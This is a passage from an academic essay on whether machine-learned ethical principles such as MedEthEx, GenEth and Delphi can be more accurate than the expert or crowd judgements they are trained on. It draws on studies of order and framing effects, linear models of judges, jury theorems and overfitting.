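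At the end, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than killing someone as a foreseen side effect of it. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that, although everyone had read every case by then, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read the switch case first, against 46 per cent if they had read the push case first. The figure was 70 per cent when the order of a second pair of cases also encouraged drawing distinctions, and 28 per cent when both orders discouraged it. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, these figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

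Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers sometimes use their skill to find principles for verdicts that had other causes. He doesn't say that these principles are false, since someone could find a true one this way.

An effect like this could change which duties GenEth's principle contains, because GenEth takes its cases one at a time. Suppose its ethicist gives the two trolley cases the same scores, because in each one person dies and five live. If she judges the switch case first, she may well accept the switch and then reject the push. The program will detect a contradiction and prompt her for another feature, and she may add a duty not to use people as means. If she judges the push case first, she may reject both acts, and the program will find no contradiction and won't prompt her for another feature.

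### Asking people to think harder

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions under which experts would do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made a random half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question and urged them to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This raised the median time spent on the first trolley case from 49 to 98 seconds.

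Philosophical expertise did not reduce the effect of order. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average rating for the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The study had at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and the others in how much order affected their ratings, and it detected none.

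Professors who specialised in ethics seemed to do slightly worse than other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26 per cent rated the acts as equivalent when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution because they had only about a hundred specialists and made many such comparisons.

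They also tested *framing*, meaning the effect of describing the same facts in different words. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A would save 200 of them for certain, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman combined the results with those of a similar case about a nuclear accident:

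| Chose the gamble | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Most of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, but this did not protect them. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about that number should be indifferent between them, and a small influence may be enough to decide the choice. Still, the wording changed the answers of about half the philosophers.

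The 2012 result about principles did not replicate. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after reading the switch case first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. Only 66 of them did not know of the earlier research and took part under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few for a proper comparison.

A related effect did appear among philosophers. Of those who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming someone less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about pushing him. The effect of order on philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases is therefore fairly well established, but it is much less clear how much such influences affect the principles they accept.

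The delay is also a limited test of reflection. An intuition can follow an hour's thought, and we can't learn much about such intuitions by giving people an extra minute.

### Actors, observers and sharks

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether moral intuitions depend on who has to act. Their first case came from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to have 20 captives shot, but will free 19 of them if a visiting botanist agrees to shoot one. The visitor is "you" in one version and Jim in the other. They asked 62 philosophers at a conference and 40 undergraduates whether the visitor was morally obliged to shoot.

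In the second experiment, 49 philosophers said whether it was permissible to flip the switch in a trolley case. Tobia and colleagues compared their answers with those that other researchers had earlier collected from undergraduates. The table gives the percentages who said yes:

| | Undergraduates | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| You are obliged to shoot | 19 | 36 |
| Jim is obliged to shoot | 53 | 9 |
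| You may flip the switch | 65 | 89 |
| John may flip the switch | 90 | 64 |

Hardly anyone thinks that morality makes an exception for "you", so both groups seem to have made mistakes, though in opposite directions. The undergraduates demanded or allowed more of other people than of themselves, while the philosophers did the reverse. One could say that the philosophers believed they had better motives than Jim, or a stronger duty to take on hard tasks. Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone offering this defense would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that it is true.

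The groups were small. If the 62 philosophers were evenly divided, 36 per cent was about eleven people and 9 per cent about three. Another experiment soon reproduced the effect, according to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, and also found that the clean smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgements. But later work on actors and observers has produced contrary results.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people in a large online experiment. They preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards. They found no evidence that judgments depend on whether the agent is "you", and they suspect that this effect does not exist in either group.

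In another case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can lure it away by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected lay people's answers but not the philosophers'.

Across all five cases, framing affected both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the cases were analyzed separately, framing clearly affected the philosophers only in a version of the disease problem. Under a more lenient statistical test, it affected the philosophers in three cases and the lay people in four.

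Horvath and Wiegmann see a real advantage for philosophers in some cases, especially the shark case. But they did not correct for testing several cases, and Wiegmann has acknowledged that the shark result would no longer be significant if they had. He still expects it to hold up in further experiments. Even if it does, nobody could have predicted without experiments that training would help in the shark case but not in cases about disease.

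They also mention newer evidence that irrelevant options influence moral philosophers. For a health worker, an irrelevant option might be one that no ethicist would recommend, such as lying to the patient about his diagnosis. Adding that option should not change whether accepting the patient's refusal is better than trying again.

These results are a problem even if intuitions only reveal what an ethicist is already committed to, because, as Horvath points out, a biased judgement can misrepresent her commitments too. A constructivist who wants to know what follows from her values therefore has nearly as much reason to worry as an intuitionist.

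### The expertise defence

Most early experiments on moral intuitions tested students and other lay people. The *expertise defence* is the reply that distortions in lay people's intuitions do not discredit those of trained philosophers, just as ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity do not discredit those of mathematicians. The Andersons' preference for ethicists over the public depends on a claim of this sort.

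Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* distinguishes two versions of the defence. Philosophers may have better intuitions, meaning that irrelevant things affect their intuitions less, or they may use their intuitions better, for example by recognising unreliable ones and setting them aside. The experiments on verdicts test only the first claim. The questions about double effect come closer to testing the second, so their mixed results matter.

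Some defenders argue by analogy with other fields in which training improves intuition. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that this strategy doesn't have to identify a particular ability that philosophers acquire. But fields differ in how they train people. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen reports an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues that many experts learn from clear and immediate feedback. A chess player who misjudges a position soon loses a piece, and a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a philosopher who misjudges a moral case may keep winning arguments about it for decades.

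Bioethicists get some feedback on their verdicts. They may learn, for example, that a patient later regretted refusing treatment. Colleagues also criticise their verdicts, but those colleagues have had much the same training, so an ethicist can learn from their criticism to agree with her profession whether or not it is right.

Philosophical training does seem to improve some skills. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than other groups did. These skills are useful to a bioethicist, but someone can evaluate arguments well without having steadier first reactions to cases, and a person who argues well is also good at defending a reaction she ought to drop.

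### Do the experiments test the right judgements?

Rini finds it puzzling that philosophers' answers in the experiments shifted with the order of the cases. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years already has a view about it, so we would expect her to repeat that view in a survey, whatever order the cases come in. We would expect this even if order distorted her opinion when she first met the cases as a student.

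Some participants may not have been experts or may not have paid attention. Others may have had no settled view and picked an answer because the survey required one. None of this would discredit the judgements that philosophers use in their work. Instability in philosophers' settled views would be more serious, but Rini thinks it would threaten the expertise defence only if philosophers were unaware of it. Considered judgements, in Rawls's sense, exclude those made with hesitation.

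Many philosophers hesitate about these cases. Rini cites the PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers that first ran in 2009. Only 47.9 per cent of respondents plainly accepted either switching or not switching in the trolley case. The rest gave answers that ranged from leaning towards one side to denying that there is a fact of the matter. Only 25.2 per cent plainly endorsed one of the three main kinds of moral theory, which are consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics.

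There is also some evidence that people can tell which of their intuitions are unstable. Rini describes a 2010 study of non-philosophers by Jennifer Cole Wright, in which the order of the cases had less effect on the judgements that people felt confident about.

Rini estimates that only about a quarter of philosophers were susceptible to the actor-observer effect, and 42 per cent to the effect of order on judgments about double effect. These figures are minimums because they are the gaps between the groups, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If 35 per cent of people shift one way and 10 per cent the other, 45 per cent are susceptible but the gap is only 25 points.

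The 2015 experiment tested part of Rini's explanation. Of the philosophers, 20 per cent claimed expertise on the trolley problem and double effect, and 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about them before taking part. The order of the cases affected both groups at least as much as it affected the other philosophers. This counts against the idea that only philosophers without settled views were affected, but it isn't conclusive, because participants described their opinions as stable after they had read the cases, and the groups were smaller than the full sample. Rini recommends a better test, which is to question the same philosophers twice and record how confident they are.

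Kauppinen argues that ethicists use their skill only when they compare cases with a theoretical question in mind. For example, someone testing the doctrine of double effect might consider a trolley heading towards five people. A bystander can turn it onto a loop of track that leads back towards them, but a large man standing on the loop would stop the trolley and die. Many people think it is permissible to turn the trolley, although this seems to use the man as a means, and their verdict counts against the doctrine. An ethicist who works in this way weighs the verdict against other cases and principles, and then colleagues criticise it. In a survey, she rates one case after another without these checks.

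If Kauppinen is right, the source of the training verdicts matters. The verdicts MedEthEx took from Buchanan and Brock's book came out of a long discussion of similar cases. An ethicist who answers GenEth's prompts one after another is more like someone taking a survey.

Some of the shifts may be reasonable. Reading the push case first might make someone notice that the switch also kills an innocent man, which is relevant. Everybody read both cases in the end, but people who read the switch case first rated it before they had seen the push case, and they might have changed that rating if they could. The question about double effect avoids this problem because it came after all the cases, and in 2015 the order of the cases made no detectable difference to philosophers' answers to it. An experiment that let people revise their earlier ratings would help test this explanation.

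The effect of "saved" and "die" is harder to explain this way. One suggestion is that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option look better under that wording and worse under the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing presumably know the numbers are exact, yet the wording influenced them as much as it influenced anyone else.

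### Are the training cases safer?

The Andersons' cases differ from most of these because they chose refusals of treatment on which ethicists agree, whereas trolley cases became famous because they are hard. The switch's average rating was close to neutral, so a small influence could move it from slightly good to slightly bad. People were surer about the push, and its rating moved much less. Together with Wright's result, this suggests that order and wording would have less effect on the verdict about the cancer patient. This is an extrapolation, however, because none of the experiments described here used refusals of treatment.

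Clear verdicts may also depend on scores that are less clear. The man who believes false rumours about his medicine stands to lose only some relief from the symptoms of a passing virus. If a vivid description led the ethicist to count this as a great loss, the beneficence score for accepting his decision would fall from −1 to −2. Under the learned rule, that one-step change would reverse the advice from accepting to trying again. A health worker could introduce the same error after training when answering questions about a new patient.

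### Which errors would the experts share?

Errors can be *noise*, which varies from one judgement to another, or *bias*, which the judgements share. Psychologists usually call order and framing effects biases, but in a set of training verdicts they could be either. If each ethicist reads the cases in a different order and with different wording, many of the resulting errors will differ between ethicists, and averaging can reduce them.

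If all the ethicists fill in the same questionnaire, its wording may bias most of them in the same direction. A majority of the philosophers in the 2015 experiment would have recommended the gamble under the "die" wording and the certain option under the "saved" wording. Asking more philosophers would have made us more confident in each majority, but it would not have made either recommendation more trustworthy.

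Designers can fairly easily guard against the effects of order and wording by shuffling the cases, describing each one in several ways, and setting aside or re-examining any verdict that changes. These checks wouldn't have been possible for MedEthEx, whose verdicts came from one published discussion and one ethicist.

Other errors would survive the shuffling because they come from the ethicists themselves. Perhaps bioethicists, whose work depends on talking, too readily treat an articulate refusal as an autonomous one. An experimenter could test this by writing two versions of a case, with the patient giving the same reasons fluently in one and haltingly in the other, and comparing the autonomy scores. So experiments can sometimes find an error that all the experts share, but only if somebody thinks of the right feature to vary and people agree that it is irrelevant.

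This method doesn't detect mistakes about how much a relevant feature matters. Suppose bioethicists all give too little weight to a patient's life when his refusal is fully autonomous. They would give the same verdict on the religious man whatever the order or wording. Varying how much harm he faces wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the amount of harm may properly affect the verdict, and the experimenter would already have to know how much difference it should make.

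## Can a principle be more accurate than the judgements it was learned from?

In many fields outside ethics, a principle learned from experts' judgements can be more accurate than the judgements themselves. Psychologists have found that a simple formula that imitates an expert often predicts the facts better than the expert does.

### Formulas that beat the experts they imitate

The American psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave the classic demonstration in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic, based on the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg worked out the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted their ratings.

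He built these formulas without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Yet most of the formulas agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

That improvement is small, but others were larger. Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, compared several studies in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one, psychology students predicted other students' grades. In another, a university's admissions committee rated applicants, and Dawes compared its ratings with what the faculty thought of the same people a few years later. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

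| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

For the "random weights" column, Dawes chose the weights at random but made sure each score counted in the right direction. These formulas did about as well as the imitations or better, and equal weights did better still. So the experts were useful mainly because they knew which facts to look at and whether each was a good or a bad sign.

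Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth's meta-analysis *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008) found the same result more broadly. Across 249 judgement tasks from 86 articles, the formula was on average more accurate than the judge, though not in every task.

Equal weights work well when the considerations tend to agree. A student with high test scores usually has good grades too, so almost any weighting puts her near the top of the list. In a refusal dilemma, autonomy favours accepting the refusal while harm and lost benefit favour trying again. The verdict then depends on the weights, so the Andersons still need to choose them carefully.

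### Where the improvement comes from

The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how an imitation can be better than the original. It compares two formulas based on the same facts about each case. One predicts the outcome as well as a weighted sum can, and the other predicts the judge's ratings as well as a weighted sum can. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her ratings and the outcome, is then

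accuracy of the judge = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The four quantities are all correlations:

- *Re* measures how well the best formula predicts the outcome. It is low if the outcome depends on luck or on facts that nobody recorded.
- *Rs* measures how well the judge's own formula predicts her ratings. It is low if she is inconsistent, or if she responds to something that the formula leaves out.
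- *G* measures how closely the predictions of the two formulas agree, and so how well the judge weighs the recorded facts.
- *C* measures whether the judge's departures from her formula match the outcome's departures from the best formula. It is positive if she notices something relevant that neither formula includes.

If we replace the judge by her formula, Rs becomes 1, because the formula predicts itself perfectly. The second half of the equation disappears, and we are left with

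accuracy of the judge's formula = G·Re

Suppose that G is 0.8, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.6 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34, and her formula's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Her departures from the formula were only noise, so removing them increased accuracy.

The table shows what happens when G or C changes and the other values stay the same.

| G | C | Judge | Judge's formula |
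|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

In the second row the judge weighs the facts badly. Her formula is still more accurate than she is, but it is not much use, because it repeats her bad weighting in every case. In the third row her weighting is so bad that her ratings tend to be high when they should be low. The formula is even less accurate than she is, because it removes the inconsistency that had weakened the effect of her bad weighting.

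In the last row the judge beats her formula because she often has a good reason to depart from it. With these numbers, she beats it whenever C is above about 0.39. Particularists would expect such reasons to be common in ethics. An ethicist who departs from a formula based on harm, benefit and autonomy because of a promise to the cancer patient, for example, is showing insight rather than making a random error.

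### Applying this to ethicists

The psychologists could compare judges with formulas because they knew the patients' diagnoses and the students' grades. In ethics, a realist could take the outcome to be how strong the reasons for trying again really are, and a constructivist could take it to be how strong the ethicist would think they are after full reflection. The equation makes sense on either view, but Rs is the only one of its four quantities we can easily measure. So the lens model shows that a learned principle could be more accurate than the judges it was learned from, but not that any actual principle is.

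MedEthEx's principle is unlikely to be more accurate than the judgements it was learned from, because the program looks for a rule that fits all its training verdicts. If one of them is a slip, the rule repeats it. When GenEth's ethicist stands by two conflicting verdicts, the program looks for a way to fit both. In the terms of the lens model, this approach treats the part of her judgement that her formula doesn't capture as insight, whereas a statistician would first suspect that it is noise.

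A different program could learn from the thousand refusals in the hospital example. MedEthEx's scores distinguish only 18 kinds of refusal, so there would be about 55 of each kind. Suppose an ethicist judges all thousand and is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A program that adopts her majority verdict for each kind would almost certainly get all 18 right. Its rule would then fail to predict about 200 of her answers, because those answers were mistakes.

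But suppose that in one of the 18 kinds, a habit of thought makes her right only 30 per cent of the time. The rule always gives her usual answer, so it is wrong about every refusal of that kind, including the 30 per cent she got right. If all the kinds are equally common, the rule is still more accurate overall, at about 94 per cent compared with her 77. If the habit affects nine kinds, she is right 55 per cent of the time and the rule only 50. Learning from her verdicts therefore exaggerates her tendencies, whether good or bad.

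### Asking more ethicists

The hospital could also ask many ethicists about the same patient and average their answers. Suppose each rates how strong the reasons for trying again are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each rating is the true value plus a bias *b* that all the ethicists share, plus an individual error. The individual errors average zero over the long run, have variance σ², and are independent. Averaging *n* ratings divides the variance by *n* but leaves the bias alone, so the expected squared error of the average is

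b² + σ²/n

If *b* is 5 and σ is 20, the figures are:

| Ethicists | Expected squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 65 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 29 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 25.4 | 5.04 |

The first ten ethicists improve accuracy a lot, but the last nine hundred barely change it. Adding more ethicists can't reduce the square root below 5, because they all share the same bias.

A hospital could reduce the bias by choosing experts whose biases differ. If bioethicists put too much weight on autonomy and older doctors too little, their errors may partly cancel. But this works only if the right weight is between the two groups' weights. If the bioethicists are already right, adding the doctors makes the average worse.

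For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual argument for large panels is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician. It has four conditions:

- There are two options, and exactly one is correct.
- Each person has the same chance of choosing correctly, and this chance is more than one half.
- The votes are independent. Once we know which option is correct, one person's vote tells us nothing more about another's.
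- People vote for the option they think is correct.

If an odd number of people vote under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to about 25 and 2 per cent.

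Ethicists could easily meet the last condition. Whether they meet the first depends on metaethics, because some anti-realists deny that there is a correct option. Constructivists can accept that there is one, provided the ethicists share the standpoint that makes it correct.

The other two conditions are harder to meet. The theorem applies to the case in front of the panel, so being right more than half the time over a whole career isn't enough. A panel could be excellent on most refusals and still do worse than chance on religious ones.

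Ethicists trained in one tradition are also unlikely to vote independently. Suppose the tradition's teaching is right about 70 per cent of dilemmas, and each ethicist applies it correctly 80 per cent of the time. One ethicist is then right in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of dilemmas. The majority of a thousand such ethicists would almost always match the teaching, so it would be right about 70 per cent of the time. If their votes were independent, the majority would almost always be right.

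### Delphi, an experiment with 1.7 million judgements

The largest attempts to learn morality from examples have used the judgements of ordinary people rather than ethicists. In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented a neural network that reads a short description of an action and gives a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". They trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, compiled from existing collections. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, where most of them worked, put a public version online.

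Delphi can respond to details that change a verdict. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi's verdicts matched the annotators' labels on 92.8 per cent of examples held back from training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, a general-purpose model OpenAI released in 2023. These figures measure agreement with the annotators, so if Delphi were more accurate than they are, some of its correct answers would count as errors.

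In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (November 2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected that Delphi in effect treats the average view as the correct one. They compared this with a contest, reported by the English scientist Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. They argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because the weight of an ox has a single, verifiable answer and morality does not.

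A 2022 revision of *Delphi* considers a similar example. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses tends to be closer. Jiang and colleagues note that a moral realist could say the same about moral judgements, while an anti-realist could treat the judgements as the material people construct morality from. They don't take sides, and they say their aims are mainly descriptive.

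The objection about the ox is right that nobody can check the answer to a moral question the way Galton's ox could be weighed, so we can't find out how large the annotators' shared bias is. But averaging works even if nobody checks the answer. The average guess of the ox's weight would have been just as close if nobody had weighed it.

Talat and colleagues' other claim is that there is no single correct answer for judgements to approximate. That would defeat the realist's argument, but it fits badly with another of their points. They note that prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe, in some areas among a majority, and they believe that such discrimination is unethical whatever the majority thinks. If so, the majority is mistaken about a question that has a correct answer. The example works better as a case of shared bias, which averaging does not remove.

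Their remarks about debate are more persuasive. A society's views change when a few people dissent and give reasons that others come to accept, as happened with slavery. An average weights every judgement equally, so a judgement backed by a good argument has no more influence than one based on prejudice. This matters less when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because most people can see the ox and few have an argument that would change everyone else's mind.

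Talat and colleagues also argue that diversity in judgements is an advantage for describing people's views but a defect in a model that has to issue verdicts. They say that wanting such diversity amounts to wanting a moral model that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that a finished moral theory has to be consistent, but the judgements someone starts from do not. This reply seems right, since reflective equilibrium and statistical averaging both produce something more consistent from conflicting judgements.

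### Whose views did Delphi learn?

Leanings that annotators share should remain in Delphi's answers even when their individual errors cancel out. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for such leanings by adapting three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Where Delphi's answers were too coarse to show the degree of agreement with a statement, the researchers tested several versions of the statement and counted how many Delphi accepted.

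On one questionnaire, Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, less to religious purity and tradition, and least to community. On another, it rated care and fairness highest and loyalty lowest. On the third, which tests two parts of utilitarianism, it agreed with every item about treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good.

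Fraser and colleagues conclude that, despite some inconsistencies, Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles associated with the groups its annotators came from. Many annotators came from a crowdsourcing site whose workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the American population, and these groups tend to emphasise autonomy, care and fairness. This evidence is indirect, because nobody gave the annotators themselves the questionnaires, but it is what we would expect if averaging removed individual quirks and kept what the annotators had in common.

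A test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights revealed other biases. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi did not agree with 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was highest, at about 6 per cent, for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the statements used "should have the right" instead, the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. So part of the problem seems to be that annotators mixed how the world is with how they think it ought to be.

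Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in the 2025 journal version than in the original. They describe the annotators as mainly educated, white Americans and accept that a model like Delphi can pick up their "systemic, shared prejudices". They also report two attempts to correct such errors.

For the first, called Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues collected about 200,000 more judgements on questions that users had asked the online version, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. The failure rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Crowdworkers made these judgements too, but the researchers chose the topics because they already thought Delphi was getting them wrong.

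The other attempt, Delphi-Hybrid, combines the network's verdicts with ten general rules, such as "do not kill", from the American philosopher Bernard Gert. It breaks a description into parts, collects verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases, and looks for a large set of verdicts that don't conflict. For example, it rejects "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone classed as neutral.

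Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult and morally serious cases, and 2 points less accurate on ordinary test cases. The correct answers for the difficult cases were the majority verdicts of five annotators, so the gain doesn't show that a principle got closer to the truth by departing from people's judgements. Delphi-Hybrid's rules made it better at predicting those judgements about genocide, where Delphi had been making mistakes that few people would make.

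Jiang and colleagues now recommend collecting judgements from many more cultures. They also point to research on *pluralistic value alignment*, which tries to represent a wider range of values in AI systems. If such a system keeps the views of different groups apart, it avoids presenting one group's bias as everybody's opinion. But it gives up the benefit of pooling judgements, which the marbles were meant to illustrate, and someone still has to decide which group's verdict to act on.

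### Simple rules and mistaken verdicts

Delphi adds some errors of its own. For example, it rates practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Goldberg's formulas couldn't behave like this. Each had only 11 weights, so it could follow a psychologist's general tendencies but not every odd rating. Delphi has 11 billion adjustable numbers, which leaves room for many irregularities. So a principle learned from judges can be more consistent than they are only if it is too simple to reproduce their slips.

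A principle *overfits* when it matches accidental features of the examples it was learned from and so does worse on new cases. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers often overfit by treating intuitive verdicts about examples as data that a theory must fit, and complicating the theory whenever a new example conflicts with it. Scientists expect some of their data to be wrong, so they may prefer a simple curve that misses a few points to a complicated one that passes through them all. Williamson thinks many intuitive verdicts come from *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead, so a theory that fits every verdict will also fit the mistakes.

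The nine kinds of refusal that are less than fully autonomous illustrate this. We score the harm at stake in each as 0, 1 or 2, score the benefit the same way, and add the two. Suppose that the worker really should try again whenever the total is at least 2, as the rival to the MedEthEx rule implies. An ethicist judges each kind once, and each verdict independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right.

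One way to learn from her is to keep a list of her nine verdicts. The chance that the whole list is right is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Another way is to consider only the six rules of the form "try again if the total is at least *k*", where *k* is a whole number from 0 to 5, and choose the one that agrees with the most verdicts, breaking ties at random. This method finds the right rule about 86 per cent of the time. It often rejects one of her verdicts, usually a mistaken one.

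Now suppose the MedEthEx rule is right, so that the worker should try again when there is some harm and no benefit at stake, but not when there is some benefit and no harm. The total is 1 in both cases, so every rule of the simple form gives them the same answer and is wrong about one of them. The list contains 0.9 mistakes on average and still has a 39 per cent chance of containing none, so the simple rules helped only when the correct rule also had that simple form.

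### Why expect ethics to be simple?

One reason to prefer simple principles doesn't depend on any view about what morality is like. When verdicts are few and noisy, a complicated principle will mostly fit the noise, so a simple one may do better even if it is only roughly true. This applies to MedEthEx, which had four or five verdicts, but it matters less as verdicts accumulate. With 55 verdicts on each of the 18 kinds of refusal, the majority verdict would be reliable wherever the ethicist was usually right, so there would be little need for a simple rule to correct it.

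Rejecting a verdict that ethicists give again and again requires a stronger reason, such as a belief that moral truth itself is simple. Physicists have some grounds for a similar belief, because simple laws have often predicted things nobody had yet observed. Moral principles have no comparable record, since their predictions are usually about what people will judge. Ross warned against assuming that morality is simple, and particularists would say that the long list of exceptions is the truth about ethics rather than noise in the data.

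Constructivists have a different reason to favor simple principles. People must be able to understand and apply a principle to accept it as a shared standard, and Rawls required an explication to be simple enough for an average competent person. If right answers depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, simplicity might help make a principle correct. For example, patients would find it hard to rely on a hospital rule with forty exceptions. But this is a reason to prefer rules that people can use, not necessarily the simplest rule that roughly fits.

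Someone who values simplicity enough could return to Bentham's single principle. A utilitarian could say that the Andersons overfitted when they gave it up, and that they should instead have rejected verdicts such as "it is wrong to kill one person to save five". Williamson's argument doesn't show that she is right, because nearly everyone gives these verdicts and they form a pattern, so they don't look like random slips. She would need evidence that a heuristic is misleading people, which Greene and Singer try to provide, or one of the other signs of bias that Huemer uses to discount intuitions in his revisionary intuitionism.

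Simplicity helps even less when a mistake shapes all of a panel's verdicts. The paternalist ethicists might give verdicts that fit the rule "try again whenever the patient could come to harm". This rule is simpler than the MedEthEx rule because it does not mention autonomy.

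## How could a learned principle be checked against anything but the experts?

If one mistake shapes nearly all of a panel's verdicts, we can't find it by averaging the verdicts or by looking for a simple rule behind them. We have to compare the principle with something other than the panel. To calibrate kitchen scales, for example, we weigh something whose weight we already know, such as a kilogram bag of sugar, and see how far off the reading is. Nobody seems to have a similar known standard for ethics.

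### Galileo's telescope

When Galileo saw mountains on the moon through his telescope, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had put them there. In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe describes how the philosopher Robert Cummins used this episode against philosophers who rely on intuitions. Cummins thought Galileo's proper response was to point the telescope at something whose size, shape, distance and colour people already knew, and see what distortions it introduced.

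Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, accepts that philosophers who adjust principles and judgements to fit each other are reasoning much as scientists do with theories and observations. But he thinks philosophers can't calibrate intuition, the source of their judgements, the way scientists can calibrate the sources of their observations.

Calibrating intuitions requires a list of correct answers from another source. Experts' intuitions can't supply it, because nobody has calibrated those either. Cases on which everyone already agrees are no test, because everyone would pass. A complete theory of the subject might supply the answers, if people accepted it for its simplicity and fertility, but anyone with such a theory could read the answers off it without consulting intuition. Cummins concludes that intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated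 only when it is not needed". Kim and colleagues put much the same dilemma to the Andersons about ethicists.

Irikefe's reply that perception would fail the same test also applies to Kim and colleagues. People knew the size and colour of ordinary objects only by looking at them, and an ophthalmologist who checks a patient's sight relies on her own sight to do it.

Irikefe cites the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that Galileo could calibrate the telescope on towers but not on lunar mountains. Galileo had to extrapolate from what he could check, so his opponents could say that the telescope might behave differently when he pointed it at the sky.

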